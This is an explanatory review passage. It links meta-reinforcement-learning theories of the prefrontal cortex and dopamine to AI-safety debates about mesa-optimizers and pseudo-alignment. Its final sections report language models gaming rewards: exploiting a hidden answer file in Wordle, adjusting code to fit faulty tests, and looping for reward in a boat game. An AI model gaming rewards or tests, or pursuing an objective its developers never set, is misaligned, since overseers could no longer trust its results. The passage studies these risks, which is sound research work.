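Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) emphasized this possibility more in a summary for general readers, which has the same title as the paper. They wrote that the prefrontal cortex uses "abstract model-based information directly encoded in dopamine".

### What the theory predicts

The paper makes two main predictions. If dopamine trains the prefrontal circuit, disrupting phasic dopamine while an animal first learns a task like the two-step task should hinder the development of model-based behavior. If the circuit gives dopamine neurons their information about the task, inactivating it should remove that information from the dopamine signal.

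There was already some evidence for the prediction about inactivation. *Medial prefrontal cortex shapes dopamine reward prediction errors under state uncertainty* (Starkweather, Gershman and Uchida, 2018), published a month before the theory, reported an experiment on mice that learned to expect a reward after a cue. In one version the reward always came. In the other it came 90% of the time, so the longer a mouse waited, the more reason it had to think no reward was coming. Inactivating the medial prefrontal cortex affected dopamine signals only in the uncertain version. This is what the theory would predict, though the mice had no choices to make.

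### Slow plasticity and fast activity

*Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of the two-level idea. Mice licked to the left or right for water, and the better side changed every 60 to 80 trials. Over many sessions, the mice became better at using recent rewards to choose a side. The experiment tested whether this slow improvement and the trial-by-trial adjustment depend on different mechanisms in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal cortex above the eyes.

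To block changes in connections, they used a light-activated inhibitor of CaMKII, an enzyme that connections need to strengthen. Five mice that received the treatment after every choice for 30 sessions learned to use reward history more slowly than five controls. In another five mice that had already mastered the task, the same treatment made no detectable difference. By contrast, silencing the region's activity in expert mice mostly abolished their use of reward history in the next choice.

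This is good evidence for the theory's central claim, because blocking plasticity affected the slow learning and blocking activity affected the fast learning. But the inhibitor leaves other kinds of plasticity intact, so quick changes in connections may still contribute to the fast learning. The researchers also did not manipulate dopamine, so the experiment doesn't show what drives the slow changes.

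After a trial with silencing, the mice largely recovered their use of earlier rewards. Erasing the activations of one of the 2016 networks would erase everything it had learned in that episode. The mice must therefore have kept a record elsewhere, and Hattori and colleagues think other regions help to maintain values. This is compatible with a theory whose "prefrontal network" includes parts of the striatum and thalamus, but it makes the theory harder to test by silencing any single area.

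There is similar evidence that the medial prefrontal cortex contributes to fast learning. In *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* (2026), silencing the area on every trial for half a session significantly slowed the mice's adjustment when the better side changed. Silencing it just after the outcome on random single trials had little effect on later choices.

Renström, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Dependent Effects of “Too Little and Too Much” Medial Prefrontal Activity*, found that inhibiting the medial prefrontal cortex in rats impaired early reversals, and that too much activity there impaired late ones. These results fit poorly with a simple version of the theory. If training builds a fast procedure in the prefrontal cortex, one would expect practised animals to depend on the area more. The researchers had expected them to depend on it less, because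 they thought attention and control matter most when reversals are new. They also describe earlier evidence on the area's role in reversal learning as mixed.

Recordings can show whether prefrontal activity changes as an animal acquires a new way of learning. In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) followed four rats as they foraged in a maze with three patches. The rats first learned which patches were most rewarding. The researchers then introduced a rule that a patch became depleted while a rat stayed in it and recovered once the rat left. As the rats learned the rule, they began to leave a good patch for another and soon return, even when the other patch had just rewarded them.

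Medial prefrontal activity also changed. In three of the four rats, the estimated value of a patch came to reset when the rat re-entered it, before any reward arrived. Rewards shifted the activity towards staying early on, but not later. Sun and colleagues consider this support for the two-level framework. The results show a new learning rule appearing in prefrontal activity, but they don't show what caused it, because the study did not examine connections or manipulate activity.

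### Is dopamine the teacher?

*Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton, 2024) is a harder test of the theory. The study trained mice on a two-step task in which one of two ports usually paid better. Dopamine reflected inferred value, as the 2018 simulations would suggest. A reward at one port reduced the dopamine response when the mouse reached the other port on the next trial.

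The researchers then stimulated dopamine neurons at the moment of the outcome. This had no significant effect on the next choice, and the data were about 20 times more likely if stimulation did nothing than if it acted like a reward. Inhibiting the neurons had no effect either. Yet real rewards at that moment strongly influenced what the mice did next. The same pulses delivered just after the first choice made the mice more likely to repeat it, which shows that the stimulation itself worked.

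This result supports the claim that fast learning in trained animals does not depend on dopamine, but it counts against the additional role that the sixth simulation gives dopamine. If the prefrontal circuit learned about rewards from dopamine, false dopamine signals at the outcome should have distorted that learning.

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues offer an explanation that also covers the rats with the levers. In their model, dopamine makes an animal more likely to repeat the action it has just taken when it is next in the same situation. The rats had just pressed a lever, so dopamine changed their preference between levers. The mice had just poked the only lit port, and strengthening that action doesn't affect the choice between left and right. The explanation would probably also cover *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning*, a study in which dopamine after the outcome did influence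 mice's later choices in a visual task. But the explanation requires dopamine to change connections fast enough to affect the next trial, and the 2018 paper expressed doubt that it can.

Other work also indicates that dopamine reflects what an animal believes about its task. The commentary *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) describes an experiment by Qian, Burrell and colleagues in which dopamine followed prediction errors computed from a belief state. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025), the prediction error that matched mice's dopamine signals barely improved predictions of their choices. Those mice had practiced for about ten days before the recordings began, so the study cannot show whether dopamine had mattered earlier. The stimulation experiment has the same limitation because it used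 highly trained animals. Neither study tests the prediction about disrupting dopamine during training.

### Learning from reward or from prediction

In Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' model, a recurrent network representing the prefrontal cortex learns only to predict the next observation. A separate network representing the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum, learns values and actions from dopamine's prediction errors. With all weights frozen, the prefrontal network tracked which port was better, and the model's choices resembled those of the mice. The model keeps the slow and fast levels of learning from the 2018 theory but does not use dopamine to train the cortex. It also fits Kuo and colleagues' finding that networks trained to predict form better belief states than networks trained on reward alone.

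The 2018 paper partly anticipated this objection. Its supplement concedes overwhelming evidence that brains learn the structure of their surroundings without reward, and says that the theory leaves room for such learning. This makes the theory more plausible but weakens the case for giving dopamine the central role. If prediction can build the belief state, dopamine may only have to teach the animal how to use it.

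Similar activity in brains and networks doesn't show which of these accounts is right. Kim, Chow and Averbeck (2025), in *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*, compared recordings from two monkeys with recurrent networks on a task in which the better option changed once per block. In both, activity shifted gradually, adding up the evidence from successive rewards until it was time to switch. But the researchers had trained their networks by supervised learning to imitate the choices of a Bayesian model. They suggest that the gradual shift may appear whatever the training method, in which case finding it in the cortex does not show how the cortex learned.

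Another difference is that the networks learn by backpropagation, which computes a separate correction for every weight, whereas in the theory, dopamine broadcasts a single error signal. Hattori and colleagues call backpropagation nonbiological and do not claim that the mouse brain uses it. The networks still learned to learn when they replaced the LSTM with simpler recurrent units that have no gates, so the effect doesn't depend on gates.

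The 2018 network's behavior in the two-step task was also more purely model-based than that of real animals. Miranda, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex*, recorded from two macaques whose choices combined model-based and model-free strategies, with the model-based one dominant. Neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a prefrontal area, and in the caudate, part of the striatum, carried model-based values. The caudate and the neighbouring putamen also carried a signal resembling a model-free prediction error. In the theory, part of the striatum belongs to the prefrontal network, so model-based values in the caudate are expected. The model-free signal is harder to explain, and Wang and Kurth-Nelson had listed the evidence for both kinds of system among their open questions.

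## Was the network a mesa-optimizer, and why did the 2019 paper cite it?

In 2019, five AI safety researchers cited the DeepMind experiments in a paper about trained models that might pursue objectives of their own. They presented the work as the closest thing to an example, but not as a proven case. By their definition, whether the network was a mesa-optimizer depends on what happens inside it, but the 2016 experiments recorded only its choices.

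### What the 2019 paper defined and what it cited

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A chess program that examines possible moves and scores the resulting positions meets this definition, but a bottle cap that reliably keeps water in does not, because its designer did the searching. Good performance alone therefore can't show that a system is an optimizer.

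Training is itself a search through possible weights. The paper calls the training process the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective, which in RL is usually the expected total reward. If training produces a model that is also an optimizer, that model is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion it searches by is its mesa-objective. The programmers choose only the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to produce good results in training.

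Hubinger and colleagues cite the 2016 paper in their related work section, writing that Wang and colleagues "claim to have produced a neural network that implements its own optimization procedure". In their summary, the network must contain its own learning procedure because it copes with extremely varied environments without retraining. They give RL² as a second example and comment that such research "seems the closest to producing mesa-optimizers of any existing machine learning research".

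This summary slightly overstates the 2016 work. Each network trained on one family of tasks, which usually differed in only one or two hidden quantities, so "extremely varied" doesn't fit. Wang and colleagues also wrote mainly of a learning algorithm, which need not be an optimizer in the 2019 sense. An agent can learn which arm is better by keeping a running count of wins and losses, without any search.

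A footnote to the paper's introduction makes a stronger claim about RL², citing it and a paper on learned gradient descent as demonstrations that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. But Hubinger and colleagues deliberately took no position on whether any existing system was a mesa-optimizer. They expected mesa-optimizers mainly among more advanced systems and thought they would be hard to identify, because researchers could see little of what happens inside a neural network and had no general, precise definition of "optimizer".

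### Why meta-RL fitted the argument

The 2019 paper argues that training can build a good response to a task into a model's weights beforehand, or the model can work one out when it meets the task. A few fixed rules are enough for tic-tac-toe, but most chess positions are new, and the best chess programs of the time searched for a move during play. The more varied the tasks, the greater the advantage of working out responses at run time. Memory also helps, because a network that can store intermediate results doesn't have to finish its whole computation before each output. Meta-RL has both varied tasks and memory, since it gives a recurrent network a new task in every episode.

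Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the effect of variety with a toy model. It measures optimization in bits, each of which halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose that training can spend P bits and that there are N task instances, each requiring a completely different policy. Giving the model the ability to do x bits of optimization for itself costs training f(x) bits. Training spends the rest on tuning policies directly and has to divide it among all N instances, but the model can apply its own x bits in full to whichever instance it faces. The best choice of x is then

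x* = argmax_x [(P − f(x))/N + x], subject to f(x) ≤ P.

The paper leaves f unspecified. If, for example, f(x) = x² and P = 10,000, setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − 2x/N = 0, so x* = N/2. Because x² can't exceed 10,000, x* stops rising at 100, which it reaches when N = 200.

| Instances (N) | Model's own optimization (x*) | Tuning per instance | Total per instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 |
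| 20 | 10 | 495 | 505 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

With few instances, nearly all the work happens in training. From N = 116 the trained model does more than half of it, and from N = 200 it does all of it. These thresholds depend on the invented cost function, and Hubinger and colleagues admit that their analysis makes many questionable simplifications. They assume, for example, that building an optimizer takes the same effort however many instances there are.

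The 2016 tasks fit the model less well than one might expect. N counts instances that need completely different policies. The two-step task had only two instances, and good policies for different two-armed bandits overlap heavily. The model also ignores how the network obtains its x bits. In the eleven-armed bandit, one pull of the informative arm narrows ten possible targets to one, which provides log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The network gets these bits by reading a number, without searching.

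### The dispute of 2020

In 2020 Adam Scholl summarised the 2018 brain paper and an interview with Matthew Botvinick for an online forum on AI alignment. Scholl considered the results a relatively clear case of mesa-optimization, and tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce it. He was alarmed that the researchers had not set out to build a second learner. By their account, one appeared whenever RL trained a network with memory on a series of related tasks.

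Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this was basic RL theory. When an agent can't observe everything that matters, its best policy must depend on what it has seen so far. In a bandit problem, that means exploring at first and then favoring the arm that has given the best rewards. Shah argued that RL can be expected to find a nearly optimal policy for such a simple problem, so the result should not change anyone's mind. Shah agreed to call the result a learning algorithm that runs in the activations, but objected to treating it as important evidence.

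Shah thought the results gave almost no evidence about whether the network searches internally, because a network can produce the same behavior by searching or by having memorized what good behavior looks like. Nevan Wichers, another participant, gave an example of a rule that needs no search: nine times in ten, pick the image that has recently brought the most reward, and otherwise pick at random.

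Hubinger agreed with Shah that the results were not new and were not evidence about the internal structure of models. The 2019 paper had stayed agnostic because of this lack of evidence about internal structure. Hubinger also thought RL² was a better example than the DeepMind work, but did not explain why. One possible reason is that some of the RL² tasks had randomly generated rewards and transitions, so the agent had much more to work out at run time than when choosing between two arms.

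Scholl couldn't see how the research "closest" to producing mesa-optimizers could fail to be evidence about them. But a system can be the most promising candidate before anyone has looked inside it. Scholl also pointed to the two-step task, where the network's choices had looked model-based, and to the RL² maze, which seemed impossible to solve reliably without some kind of search. Neither example settles whether the networks were mesa-optimizers. The DeepMind group had warned that a network could make those two-step choices without planning. The 2019 definition requires a search through candidate plans inside the network, and an agent can search a maze just by walking around until it finds the target.

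Scholl's best argument came from the 2018 paper's theory of the brain. People seem to search through options when they plan, and the prefrontal cortex is heavily involved. If the cortex acquires its abilities the way the theory proposes, then meta-RL has already produced search at least once, and it may do so in larger artificial systems even if it did not in the 2016 networks. This is a reasonable argument about future systems, but it depends on the theory's account of what trains the cortex, which is in doubt, and it assumes that the cortex and the networks differ mainly in scale.

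Part of the disagreement was about the word "search", which Scholl was inclined to use broadly. Shah answered that in a broad enough sense, any generally intelligent system trained by RL is a mesa-optimizer by definition, since it must be able to learn quickly. Under that definition, no experiment could make mesa-optimization more or less likely. Shah's point is strong, because the 2016 results support calling the network a mesa-optimizer only in a sense so broad that the claim hardly needed evidence.

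### Locating a task or learning one

Others in the discussion asked how much such a network learns at run time. It may already have a policy for every task and only need to identify which one it faces, or it may acquire an ability that it didn't gain in training. The difference matters for safety because developers could be wrong to rely on a model's lack of some ability if the model can learn it after training. Most of the 2016 experiments seem to involve identifying a familiar task, since the network had little to find out in each episode.

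Abram Demski distinguished mesa-search from mesa-control. A search process compares many possibilities before choosing one, while a controller, such as a thermostat, continually adjusts towards its target without comparing alternatives. The 2016 network may have been a controller. Demski did not find that entirely reassuring because, unlike a thermostat, a learned RL procedure can adapt to new situations and produce novel behavior.

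Demski also used the weather to show why locating and learning are hard to separate. If rain tends to persist, a model with frozen weights will predict the next day better after seeing one rainy day, which already resembles learning from a single example. If the pattern itself drifts, so that rain sometimes alternates with sun and sometimes comes in long spells, a good model has to infer which pattern currently holds. The more patterns there are, the more the model resembles a general-purpose learner. Demski suggested that at some point it may be easier for training to produce a general method of adapting than to cover every special case.

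Demski had no idea which side of the line the RL examples fell on, and after Shah's criticism described them as only a small amount of evidence. But thinking about this gradual transition still led Demski to expect more frequent inner alignment problems, in which a model's objective differs from the one it was trained on.

*Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that ordinary RL training already meets the conditions for meta-RL. The agent must have some form of memory, observations that carry information about its rewards and past actions, and a distribution of tasks to train on. Even a single maze counts as a distribution if the starting position varies, or if the agent's random choices bring it to the same place by different routes. This makes meta-RL common, but also less alarming in itself. The essay accepts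 this and says the danger lies in agents that have learned to plan.

Conjecture's main reason for expecting planning is Ortega and colleagues' analysis, which implies that the agent should weight the best action for each possible task by that task's current probability. An agent could estimate this weighted sum by considering a few likely tasks, working out the best action in each and weighting the results by probability, which would resemble planning. Conjecture acknowledges that the network might instead learn shortcuts that approximate the whole sum at once. In the eleven-armed bandit, however, the sum gives the informative arm a probability of zero, because that arm is never the best one once the task is known. The trained network still pulled it first, so a planner that accounts for this choice would also have to consider what it could learn from each action.

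### Planning inside a model-free agent

In 2023, Conjecture called the evidence for learned planning weak because it was only behavioral. Bush, Chung and colleagues looked inside an agent that plays Sokoban in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is a recurrent network with LSTM-like cells laid out to match the board, and it runs three rounds of internal computation before each move. It has no built-in model of the game.

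The researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict the agent's later moves from its activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did much better than probes given only the board. When drawn on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, several at a time, and sometimes changed when the first version wouldn't work. The predictions also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting.

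Bush and colleagues then altered these apparent plans. They built levels with a short and a long route to the boxes, and changed the agent's activations to mark the squares on the short route as "never step here" and the start of the long route as the next step. The agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they changed, compared with 28% to 34% for changes based on random probes. Similar changes to a box's route succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random probes.

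This is the kind of internal evidence that the 2020 discussion lacked, and it makes the 2019 argument more credible. Model-free training can produce something very close to search when the puzzles are varied enough for search to help. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, since it comes largely from individual examples. The probes also decode moves and pushes rather than an objective, so they don't show that the agent explicitly represents an objective, as the 2019 definition requires.

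The result doesn't carry over to the 2016 bandit network, which updated its memory only once per pull and had no need to plan. The Sokoban agent sees the whole board and has nothing to find out about its task, so it plans without having to learn the way the bandit network did. Its grid-shaped memory also suits the game. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in some other agents but left open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

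### Does the learned procedure have a different goal?

Finding an optimizer inside a network would not show that the optimizer has the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to head for doors or to head for red things, and its training performance would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that heads for red things would still navigate skilfully, but to the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues call such an agent pseudo-aligned.

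Wang and colleagues tested only performance. Reward was both the base objective and the input the network learned from, so a network pursuing what the researchers rewarded would have behaved the same as one pursuing high numbers on its reward input. The poor transfer between types of bandit isn't evidence of a different goal, because it came from a false assumption about the arms, and the network may still have been pursuing reward. The 2018 simulation in which false signals changed the network's choices is no more informative, because any competent learner would have used those signals to judge the levers.

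A good score can also come from a misunderstanding. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on small grid worlds that have a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In one world, the hidden score measures whether the agent accepts being interrupted. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27, roughly the maximum, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect.

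### Language models that learn from reward

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, trace their work to the two 2016 papers. They kept GPT-4.1's weights fixed and gave it puzzles that required combining four numbers to make 24. After each attempt, the same model, under a different prompt, scored the steps from 0 to 3, and the next prompt included the earlier attempts and their scores. Within 50 attempts the model solved 90% of the puzzles, compared with 49% when it made independent attempts and a checker picked out any correct answer. Performance fell when the researchers set all the scores to zero.

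Song and colleagues call their evidence a "duck test", meaning that if the process behaves like RL, it probably is RL. Shah's objection also applies here, because behavior doesn't show which algorithm produced it. Song and colleagues also examined the internals of another model, Qwen3-32B, and found that 597 of 2,048 attention heads (the components that select which earlier text to use) responded to the size of the reward. This shows that the model distinguishes good attempts from bad ones, but a model that only imitated its best attempts would need to do that too.

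Another of their tests is harder to explain as locating a familiar task. Guided by a score, the model had to reproduce the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended. It kept improving over 200 attempts, while independent sampling soon levelled off. Still, the model had more help than the 2016 network. The researchers labelled the score "Reward" in the prompt and told the model when to try something new or improve on its best attempts, so they supplied part of the learning strategy.

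Learning from reward within a prompt can also lead a model to game the reward. In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), GPT-4o and early o1 models found ways to game their tasks after repeatedly reflecting on earlier attempts. *COBALT* (2026) finds that newer models still do this when they write code and receive feedback from faulty tests. They can't change the tests, so they adjust their programs to fit the incorrect feedback. Training on examples with faulty feedback reduced this behavior but did not eliminate it.

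Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) observed how such behavior develops over time in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. Models played ten games of Wordle in a row, remembered the earlier games, and could explore a file system that contained a hidden file with the answer. Three of the five models found and used the file, often only after several games, and then almost always used it again. The other two, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, never did. The pattern resembles exploration followed by exploitation in a bandit problem. But the models may have reused the file simply because, once they had found it, its location was already in the prompt.

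These cases show a gap between the reward or test and what the designers wanted, which is a different problem from a gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. In a boat-racing game that Çağatan and Zhao used, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares to collect reward instead of completing laps. The reward was a poor measure of the task. A pseudo-aligned mesa-optimizer might instead give up reward to pursue a different objective.

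Language models also differ from the 2016 network, which was relatively simple to analyse because the same reward trained its weights and guided the procedure it learned. Developers train a language model on other objectives, and a reward in the prompt is only part of its input. When the model games that reward, its behavior alone doesn't show whether it is following its training too literally or pursuing an objective its developers never trained it to have.
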